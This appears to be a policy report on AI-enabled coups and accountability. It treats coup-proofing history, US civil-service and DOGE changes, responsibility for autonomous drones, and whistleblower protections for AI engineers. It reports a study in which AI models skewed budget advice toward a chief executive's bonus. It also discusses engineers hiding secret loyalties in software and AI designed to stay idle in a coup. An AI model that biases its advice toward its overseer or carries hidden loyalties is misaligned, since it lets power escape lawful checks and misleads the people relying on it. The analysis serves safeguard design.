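The Baath party took power in Iraq in 1968, and three of the five members of its ruling council came from the town of Tikrit. This embarrassed the party, and in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or home town. Saddam Hussein, who became president in 1979, still used party files on each member's tribal ties to put trusted men in key posts and sideline those he doubted. He also married two of his daughters to important officials.

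Iraq's regime created rival security agencies with overlapping roles after Nazim Kzar, then its only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup in June 1973. One of them had 5,000 staff, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. Shared guilt helped keep the agencies' members loyal. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison held by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived, and others who did such work could expect the same fate if the regime fell.

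The second army, the Republican Guard, grew too large to fill with trusted men. In 1980 it was little more than a brigade, which Saddam had filled with party members and, increasingly, men from Tikrit. During the war with Iran he expanded it to 28 brigades, so he had to recruit competent officers and college students from many communities. After the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the Republican Guard.

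Quinlivan calculated how quickly a ruler runs short of men from his own community. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population. To raise 10,000 men aged 20 to 39 from a single community, a ruler needs a community of more than 70,000, even if every man of that age joins. If one person could control 20 armed robots, 500 operators could replace the 10,000 men. A community of about 3,600 could supply them, so a ruler who once had to arm strangers could recruit entirely from his clan.

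### Why insecure rulers accept worse subordinates

Choosing officials for loyalty has usually meant accepting worse work. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Gehlbach calls the first model of this trade-off. In their model, a vizier must decide whether to protect the ruler or side with his enemies. An able vizier is better at judging which plots will succeed, and therefore when it is safe to betray the ruler.

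Suppose half of all plots will succeed if the security chief joins them. He gains 2 by staying loyal and 5 by joining a plot that succeeds, but loses 10 if he joins one that fails. A dull chief can't tell which plots will succeed. He would lose 2.5 on average by joining, so he always stays loyal. An able chief recognises the plots that will succeed and joins those. The ruler could promise him more than 5 to stay loyal, but can keep that promise only by staying in power, so the chief has the least reason to believe it when the plot is most likely to succeed.

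A secure ruler, who seldom faces a strong plot, can accept this risk in return for good work. An insecure one prefers a less able chief. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called this account a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) derives a similar trade-off from what subordinates could expect if the dictator fell. An able subordinate has better prospects under a successor than a less able one does, and so has less reason to keep the present ruler in power.

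### Competence from a machine

If software does the skilled work, a ruler can put his nephew in charge of the security service with much less loss of competence. This argument assumes that a developer can make the software both capable and loyal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) offers some support. It reports experiments that trained AI agents to protect the interests of whoever they acted for when dealing with a counterpart who had different information. The training did not lower the agents' scores in mathematics or story comprehension, and training on those subjects alone did not make them comparably loyal. But guarding a client's secrets in a test is very different from helping a president break the law.

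But the dull chief stayed loyal because he could not tell a strong plot from a weak one. If the nephew's software can tell him, he becomes as dangerous as the able chief. The ruler gains only if the software also monitors the nephew and reports to the ruler. The ruler then depends on the engineers who maintain it. They have to be competent, and if they built a secret loyalty into the software, they would have a better opportunity for treason than most viziers had. The ruler may therefore face the trade-off between loyalty and competence when choosing engineers instead of a security chief.

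*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI can relocate across borders, is hard to punish, and can only simulate the loyalty and sacrifice that such states demand of their servants. The last point seems weak, because a ruler can manage without devotion if the AI obeys.

### Why selection undoes numbers

If each of n staff independently reports an abuse with probability p, the chance of at least one report rises with n. But if there is a probability q that the ruler has vetted the whole staff for obedience, so that none of them will report, the chance falls to (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)^n). However large the staff, this can't exceed 1 − q, which is one half when q = 0.5. The table uses p = 0.02.

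| Chance that the ruler has vetted the whole group (q) | 5 staff | 100 staff | 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 65% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 10% |

If q is 0.5 and the office has 100 staff, halving q raises the chance of a report by 22 percentage points, while hiring another 900 people raises it by only 7 points.

Under the formula, vetting works on either everybody or nobody, which fits an office where a minister replaces the whole staff at once. Vetting people one by one is less reliable. Suppose it wrongly passes one appointee in twenty, and each of those would report wrongdoing. The chance that nobody reports would then be 77 per cent with five appointees, but less than 1 per cent with 100.

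Selection also weakens a veto. Suppose each of five irreplaceable engineers has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order. If vetting lowers that chance to 2 per cent, the chance that all five comply rises from 17 to 90 per cent.

A ruler may not have to vet most of his forces. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggested in the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a loyal tenth could be enough if the rest did nothing. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. If the loyal tenth seizes the main buildings and announces victory on the radio, and nobody contradicts it, the others may conclude that resistance is hopeless, even though most of them would have liked to resist. Davidson applied the same reasoning to AI systems that are designed to do nothing in a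 constitutional crisis.

### Hiring and access in Washington

Since 2025 the American government has taken several steps that give the president more say over who works for it and who can use its systems. None of them proves an intention to seize power, and the administration has defended them on other grounds.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered each agency to set up a team of at least four to work with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Agency heads were to choose the members in consultation with DOGE's administrator. A typical team would have a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Under the order, agencies had to give DOGE full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Its stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient, and officials also spoke of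 finding waste and fraud.

Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, left in February after a reported dispute over DOGE's access to sensitive records. Trump replaced her with Leland Dudek, a manager who said the agency had put him on leave for helping DOGE. A federal judge then restricted DOGE's access, but in June the Supreme Court let it use the records while the case continued. The government had argued that DOGE needed them to modernise the agency's systems and detect fraud. A new administration can reasonably want people it trusts to do such work. But King's departure suggests that one senior official's refusal achieves little when the president can quickly appoint someone more willing.

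The agency's other staff could still report what they saw. In August 2025 its chief data officer, Charles Borges, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud system without independent security oversight. The agency said the data were secure. If the DOGE team had been the only staff left who understood the systems, Borges would not have been there to complain. By November 2025, Kupor was saying DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

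The Office of Personnel Management also tried to learn applicants' attitudes before agencies hired them. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reports that the office required an essay question on how applicants would "help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities". More than 70,000 job postings included it. Anews' *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (2026) reports that the jobs ranged from crane operator to nuclear materials courier. The office had defended the question as optional and said agencies could not base hiring decisions on political beliefs. In September 2026 Judge George O'Toole blocked further use of the question but declined to stop agencies from considering answers they already had.

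Schedule Policy/Career, the new class of more easily dismissed employees, affects people after they are hired. On 3 June 2026 the president signed an order placing posts in it. Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* describes this as completing a project from his first term. *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) puts the number of posts at close to 8,000, about a sixth of the 50,000 estimated earlier. *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that agencies had one week to reclassify them. The administration said it wanted to stop career staff from obstructing an elected president. If these posts include the people who set the rules for an agency's AI systems, the president gains the most control over dismissals in the jobs where one person's objection could affect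 the most cases.

The administration has also claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, lets it dismiss officials despite the civil service laws. In June, a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the dismissals broke civil service law. He wrote that the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). The ruling may not help the holders of the 8,000 reclassified posts much, because the reclassification removed most of the protections that other officials can invoke.

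### When chosen loyalists turn

Like Kzar, Rifaat al-Asad turned on the man who had trusted him. His brother Hafez, the president of Syria, had given him command of the Defense Companies, a force meant to protect the regime. When Hafez fell ill in 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him, and early the next year their troops confronted each other in Damascus for weeks. Hafez had other units that were loyal to him. According to Quinlivan, the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's force. Rifaat backed down and went into exile.

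In 1995 two officials married to Saddam Hussein's daughters fled to Jordan. One of them, Hussein Kamel, told United Nations inspectors about the Iraqi weapons programmes he had run. One of the most damaging reports on the regime therefore came from a man Saddam had brought into his family. Both men later returned to Iraq and were killed.

Building a rival force can also provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), Erica De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival forces, but creating a new one made an attempt more likely in the following year. Officers who see a rival force growing may decide to act before it is ready. A robot army might provoke human officers in the same way, because they would see their replacements arriving.

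Findings differ on how well coup-proofing works overall. Powell (2017) cites several studies that find it makes coups less likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that it gives rulers more time but leaves the general risk high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best method depends on whether the plotters are senior or lower-ranking officers.

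Each member of a small circle also matters more. Saddam could lose one guardsman without noticing, but a ruler whose robots are split evenly among five operators loses a fifth of his force if one defects, and the defector probably knows what the other four have done. The ruler therefore has good reason to pay his operators well, watch them and implicate them in his crimes. Loyalists do sometimes break with a ruler, but Kamel served Saddam for years before he talked.

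### Keeping one person from choosing everyone

Legislators can lower q by dividing the power to appoint. With *staggered terms*, five operators might each serve ten years, with one post opening every two years, so a president would choose only two in a four-year term. This fails if the president can dismiss the other three. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could probably prevent that only through protections for lower-ranking staff, of the kind Furman upheld.

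Cross-party appointment would put people with different loyalties in these posts. If the president's party chose three operators who would never report an abuse, and the opposition chose two who would each do so with probability 0.3, the chance of a report would rise from zero to 51 per cent. But the two could not block an order unless the rules required all five to agree. They might also leak lawful plans to embarrass the president, which would bear out the critics' complaint about officials who resist. A duty to report to senior members of both parties, like the one Maurer proposes for generals, would limit that danger. In the United States the president would still have to make the appointments, or at least control who did, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't itself appoint officials who carry out the law.

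Saddam guarded against coups by having his agencies watch one another, but they all reported to the same leadership. A similar method could check a president if operators answered to different bodies. If one answered to the department, another to an inspector general and a third to a court, the president would need to win over all three institutions to keep an abuse quiet. This protection depends on the institutions' independence, which a president can attack, as the mass firings of inspectors general show.

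Reporting lines may influence AI systems too. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. The cut would help the chief executive meet an income target and earn a $250,000 bonus. Every model was told to be objective, but the instructions varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

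Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was about to narrowly miss its target than when it was about to meet it. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for the auditor. The difference between the chief executive and auditor groups could be chance (p = 0.065), but the difference between the chief executive group and the other two combined was clearer (p = 0.027). Three of the eight models showed no significant increase when they reported to the chief executive. This was a modest effect in a business exercise, and nobody asked the models to break the law. But even the models reporting to the auditor tended to favour the chief executive's bonus, so a separate reporting line did not make them neutral.

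## Who must refuse when an autonomous system carries out the order

The operators, planners and engineers who remain in an automated force need to know which orders they must refuse, but the existing rules suit a soldier who hears an order and carries it out himself.

### The rule for soldiers

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows a defendant to plead superior orders only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The United States never joined the court, but its Manual for Courts-Martial similarly makes orders a defence unless the accused knew they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. American military judges held Lieutenant Calley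 to that standard when he claimed his captain had ordered the killings at My Lai.

Both rules give a soldier a strong reason to refuse by taking away an excuse. They apply to a person who receives an order, and depend on what that person knew or should have realised. An autonomous weapon instead receives settings, such as a type of target, an area and a period of hours, which people may enter weeks before it fires. No court can try the weapon. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that even the person who operates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

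### An order to forty drones

Suppose a general wants to clear a peaceful protest from the square outside a parliament. His army has forty armed drones, which it bought to guard its bases. They detect and shoot anyone who stays inside a marked zone after two recorded warnings. The general decides to mark the square as such a zone from 18:00 on Friday.

The order is unlawful almost anywhere. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow officials to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. If the general sent a hundred soldiers, each of them would see the crowd before firing. Seven people have a part in the order to the drones, including two who finished their work years earlier:

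| Person | When | What the person knows | Is the illegality manifest to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Three years before | The drones will guard military bases | No, because no order exists yet |
| Legal reviewer of the weapon | Two years before | The design, the test results and the intended use | No, because guarding a base can be lawful |
| General | Monday | Everything | Yes |
| Legal adviser | Tuesday | The general has asked whether troops may close the square because of an armed threat | Probably not, unless she asks about the threat and the weapons |
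| Mission planner | Wednesday | Coordinates, hours, and the rule to shoot after two warnings | Only if he looks up the coordinates |
| Maintainer | Friday morning | Forty drones need charging and live ammunition | No |
| Operator | Friday, 17:55 | The zone is ready to activate | Only if her screen shows the crowd |

Only the general, who gives the order, is certain to recognise the crime. Together, the other six have most of the facts they would need to recognise it, but a court would judge each on what he or she knew. The general had to lie only to the legal adviser, because the ordinary division of work kept the others from seeing the whole plan.

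They could still ask questions. The planner may not be able to tell that the order is unlawful, but he can decline to enter the coordinates until someone tells him what is there, much as Colonel Kim declined to clear the helicopters into Seoul. A duty to ask would therefore apply to this order earlier than a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The drawbacks are that questions take time and that armies have good reasons to keep the purpose of many missions from the people who prepare them. Legislators could limit the duty to operations inside the country, where speed and secrecy usually matter less. The general could lie, but a written record of his answer would be evidence against him later.

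### Whether the commander answers alone

The simplest rule would make the commander answer for whatever the drones do. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain, who is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. He argues that a commander who authorises a system to attack certain targets has delegated the execution but not the responsibility. Filler thinks the commander exercises judgement when she sets the system's limits, so she must not use a system whose effects she can't reasonably foresee.

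The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that in some cases nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If its programmers had warned the army that it might choose its own targets, blaming them would be unfair, because they could neither predict nor control its choices. The commander could not control those choices either, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

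Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever such a weapon does. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), would divide responsibility among the soldiers and civilians who build the weapons and decide how to use them. Filler regards any gap as an institution's own choice, whether deliberate or negligent. He adds that human decisions under stress are opaque too, and that software may leave a better record of what went into a decision. These replies show that a state can always find someone to hold responsible. They are less convincing on fairness, because agreeing to take the blame for an unforeseeable killing does not make an officer deserve it.

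The protest involves no responsibility gap, because the general wanted the drones to shoot people and they did. There might have been one if he had set up the zone to stop an armed group and students had walked into it after the loudspeakers failed.

But convicting the general afterwards does not save anyone in the square, and he may not fear a trial if he expects to be running the country by then. If the operator knows that he alone will answer for the attack, she has less reason to ask what it is for. A rule that blames only the commander therefore does little to make anyone else refuse.

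### The person who activates the drones

The operator is the last human who can stop the attack, and she is closest in position to the soldier in Article 33. A duty to refuse is fair to her only if she can meet it. Under the Basic Principles, a law enforcement official loses the defence of superior orders if he knew that the order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. An operator whose screen shows only battery levels and a green light has no such opportunity in practice.

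Filler warns that senior leaders can exploit this by pleading that they knew too little about the system, shifting the blame to operators who had no practical way to intervene. To make the operator's duty real, an army would have to show her live pictures of the zone, tell her the mission's purpose and legal basis, and let her stop it without anyone's permission. She would then know nearly as much as a soldier in the square, but she would be one person instead of a hundred.

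### Moving judgement into the design

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that a human override at the last moment is the least reliable way to correct a military system's mistakes. Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers look for other signs, such as how a van moves and how close it comes to known threats. Santoro reasons that if these signs are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can use them too. If the situation is too unusual for the model, he doubts that a tired soldier with seconds to decide would do better.

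Any method will sometimes miss a bomb and sometimes kill a harmless driver, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro thinks an army should decide how to balance the two risks before it deploys the system, according to its doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as attacks drifting from the expected pattern. He would grade responsibility by role and fault. An engineer who ignored a known defect or a procurement officer who skipped the proper checks would bear more responsibility than someone who followed established procedures in good faith.

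This is a good argument about mistakes, but the white van example assumes a commander who wants to spare civilians, and the general does not. His drones would make no errors, and an operator watching for drift would see none, because the attacks would match the pattern he had set.

The programmer could still have prevented the attack by making the drones reject any zone inside the country unless a second authority approved it. She had months to think of this, while the operator had five minutes. If her employer had told her to leave the restriction out, she could have refused to continue. But she would have been objecting to an attack that might never happen, and the rules on manifestly unlawful orders would not have required her to refuse. It would be useful to give designers a duty to build in such limits and to have a regulator check that they did.

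Existing duties on programmers are narrower. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since 8 September 2026 makes developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI writes for them. The drones could still shoot protesters even if their software met all three standards.

The legal reviewer has a clearer duty to object. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A reviewer could approve the drones only for guarding bases, and the operator could then refuse to use them anywhere else without judging the protest. But a reviewer assesses the weapon and its expected uses, so she can't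 refuse an order given two years later.

The legal reviewer may also have little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a directive of 28 September on anti-drone weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wants legal reviews of these weapons finished within 10 days of the reviewer receiving the necessary information. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. A weapon that shoots down drones raises fewer legal questions than one that shoots people, so 10 days may be enough. But if the Pentagon extended this approach to other weapons, refusing would take a reviewer more effort than approving.

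### American rules after January 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Of the seven people in the example, this last requirement most clearly covers the general and the operator.

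On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The public text does not support this, because it mentions neither the directive nor human judgement over force, though it refers to a classified annex. In July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described the requirement as Pentagon policy.

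The memorandum did make the requirement less secure. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, and set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. The directive is not a statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put any-lawful-use clauses in its contracts for AI services. He also told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the strategy's seven priority projects develops AI agents to support battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution".

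A more direct threat to the directive came on 5 June, when President Trump signed a memorandum instructing the Pentagon to rewrite it, the Arms Control Association reports.

Congress could require human judgement by statute, and neither the board nor a new directive could remove that requirement. Most of the bills would make the commander responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the Senate's draft defence bill as requiring commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force. Senator Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement, according to The Debrief's *We must act now*. In the protest, that commander would probably be the general or someone he had chosen.

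Other proposals would do more for the person who might refuse. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), Senator Gillibrand wants the people who make high-consequence decisions to have documented authority and a practical ability to override the system or shut it down. In the House, the bipartisan Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This check would help a commander who wanted to avoid a mistake, but it would not affect the general, who chose the square himself.

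The Senate text would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that autonomous weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The House committee's version mostly leaves the Pentagon to update its own directive. Democrats, who will control both chambers in the next Congress, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500.

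### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other arms. Prompt Media's Romanian article *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible new instrument on 4 September 2026. It also reports the UN's position that states and individuals remain responsible for these weapons because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Under that principle the drones cannot be blamed, but it does not determine which of the seven people should have refused.

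Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed negotiating binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Around 100 countries supported binding rules at the review conference in Geneva in November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block the rules. On 21 November the conference gave the experts another two years without deciding whether their text would be binding. The experts are due to recommend its legal form in 2028.

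Supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee vote in October. A treaty negotiated there would not need the consent of the major military powers, but it would not bind any that stayed out.

Even a binding protocol might not protect the protesters. The convention applies to armed conflicts, and a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. The negotiators could give a new protocol a wider scope, but governments that don't want limits in war are unlikely to accept them in domestic policing.

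### Who answers for an automated benefit decision

Civil law has a similar problem with the minister's list of 6,000 opponents, because no clerk decides any of the cases. Some statutes solve it by naming an official. Under section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, a computer program's decision counts as the department Secretary's, so a claimant always has someone to appeal against. But the Secretary may never hear of the list, and she is answerable for thousands of decisions a day that she could not examine.

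Without such a provision, a court may find that nobody made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official had used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to settle an Australian taxpayer's debt for about A$839,000. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter did not record a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The third judge objected that the law had to keep up with automated decision-making.

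A department could instead assign the duty to whoever releases a batch of decisions. Before the 6,000 payments stopped, that official would have to read a sample of the files and sign a statement of the legal ground for stopping the payments. Like the drone operator, she would need the power to halt the job. She would have a better chance of recognising the wrong than any of the sixty clerks had, because she would see the whole list of names.

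## Reporting duties and protections for engineers and contractors

The official who signs for a batch of benefit decisions works for the government, but the engineer who can see what the software is doing often works for a supplier. American employers can usually dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a few narrow statutes determine whether the engineer can report an abuse and keep her job.

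Suppose her company runs an AI model for a federal immigration agency. While fixing a fault, she finds that the agency's staff have been giving the model recordings of journalists' phone calls and asking it to identify their sources. Federal law generally requires a court order to record such calls, and she can't find any mention of one.

### Protection for contractors' staff

The main protection for an engineer employed by a federal contractor is section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code. It forbids federal contractors, subcontractors and organisations that receive federal grants from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for certain disclosures. Section 4701 of Title 10 has nearly the same terms for companies that work for the Pentagon or NASA.

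She doesn't have to prove her accusation, but she must reasonably believe that she has evidence of one of these wrongs:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- gross waste of federal money
- an abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a violation of law related to a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Recording the calls without a court order would be a violation of law. She could argue that the violation relates to the contract because the agency used her company's model to analyse the calls. Her company might reply that the agency made the recordings with other equipment, and that the statute covers only breaches in how someone won or carried out the contract. She could also call the recording an abuse of authority, which section 4712 defines as an arbitrary use of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's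 mission or with the success of the contract.

Her protection also depends on whom she tells. She can tell a member of Congress, a congressional committee, an inspector general, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, the federal official who manages the contract, a law enforcement agency, or a court. She can also tell someone at her own company whose job includes investigating misconduct. If she tells only her team leader, whose job doesn't include that, the company could argue that the disclosure wasn't protected.

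If the company dismisses her, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and can take up to 180 more if she agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and legal costs. If the agency head rejects her complaint, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue the company before a jury. She must show that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

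This test favours the employee. But the agency head who first rules on her complaint may be the person who ordered the recordings, so her right to go to court matters more than it would in a dispute over an inflated invoice.

### Where the protection stops

Some oppressive surveillance breaks no rule. If the agency had bought the journalists' location records from a data broker, it could have argued, as American agencies have, that it needed no warrant. If that argument is right, the engineer has no violation to report. The engineer probably couldn't report a danger to public health or safety either, because tracking people doesn't usually create one.

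Staff at AI companies have faced the same problem. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

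Coverage can also depend on who buys the model and how. If the agency buys an ordinary commercial licence from a reseller, the developer could deny being a subcontractor, a term neither statute defines. If a city police force buys the licence with its own money, or a foreign army buys it, there is no federal contract or grant, so neither statute applies.

Neither statute lists journalists among the recipients or mentions refusal. The company may not punish the engineer for telling the inspector general about the calls, but it can dismiss her for not doing her work if she then refuses to restore the agency's service. State law may help her. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in something that would break state or federal law, and many AI companies are headquartered there.

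Officials may also press the company to get rid of her. Both statutes prohibit reprisals even when an official requests them, unless the request is a directive that the company must follow and the official has authority to give. An agency could exploit this exception by ordering the company to take her off the contract.

### Intelligence contractors

If the customer were the National Security Agency (NSA), neither statute would protect the engineer. Both exclude the intelligence community, and neither covers a disclosure by a contractor's employee if it concerns an intelligence agency's activities or if the employee learned the information while working for one. The Pentagon's procurement rules repeat the exclusion in *Subpart 203.9*. Section 4712 also creates no right to disclose classified information.

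She would have to rely on section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Its main list of recipients for disclosures consists of supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, and the congressional intelligence committees and their members. The list does not include members of Congress who sit on neither committee.

Section 3234 leaves enforcement to the president and, unlike section 4712, does not give whistleblowers a right to sue. A whistleblower who has accused the president's staff of unlawful surveillance therefore depends on the president for protection.

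An engineer whose company supplies the FBI's intelligence branch might have no protection under either section 4712 or section 3234. Section 4712 excludes the branch because it belongs to the intelligence community, and section 3234 expressly excludes the FBI.

### The contractor bill

The Senate passed a version of the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act on 21 May 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), and the House passed its own on 20 July. Representative Eric Burlison told the House that day that the housing department's inspector general had found that weak protection discouraged contractors from coming forward (Congressional Record, 2026).

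Both versions would protect a person who refuses an order that would require her to break a law related to a contract. This would be the first such protection in the two contractor statutes, but it might not cover the engineer. If agency staff made the recordings, she might not be breaking any law herself by restoring their service. The wording also lacks the "reasonably believes" test that applies to disclosures, so she might lose her protection if a court later found the order lawful.

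The bills would remove the exception for official directives and declare that no executive official has authority to request a reprisal. They would also stop a company from using an arbitration agreement to keep a whistleblower out of court. They would protect contractors as well as their employees, though probably not a company that objects to uses the government considers lawful, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

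The main difference is that the Senate version would delete the intelligence exclusions and the House version would keep them. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported after the House vote that the chambers had to settle their differences before the bill could go to the president. The Senate version would let an engineer at an NSA supplier sue over a reprisal, but she still could not give classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it.

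### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill covers any violation of federal law in the "development, deployment, or use" of AI, including a government customer's use of AI for unlawful surveillance. Supporters have mostly presented it as a law for people inside AI companies who see safety risks.

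The bill applies with or without a federal contract, so the engineer could report a city police force, or an agency that had bought its licence from a reseller, as long as the use broke federal law. The bill also has no intelligence exclusion, but it protects only lawful acts, so it would not cover leaking classified documents.

It would also protect her if she reported that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law required a response. That would help someone worried about an unsafe model more than someone worried about lawful tracking of journalists.

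The bill defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce who pays for work. Courts do not usually read "person" to include the federal government, so the agency's own engineers would probably still have to rely on civil service law. The bill also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, and a company might use this exclusion to dispute cases in which officials had misused ordinary office software.

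If the company punished her, she would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if he did not decide within 180 days. She could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no confidentiality or arbitration agreement could waive these rights.

| What the engineer does | Protection now | Under the contractor bill | Under the AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a member of Congress that a civilian agency broke federal law | Yes, if the breach relates to a federal contract or grant | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
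| Tells an intelligence committee, lawfully, that the NSA broke federal law | Yes, but no right to sue | The Senate version adds a right to sue | Yes |
| Tells a newspaper | No | No | No |
| Refuses to restore the service | Only under some state laws | Yes, if restoring it would make her break the law | No change |
| Reports surveillance that breaks no rule | Rarely | Rarely | Only if it creates a serious danger that the company mishandles |

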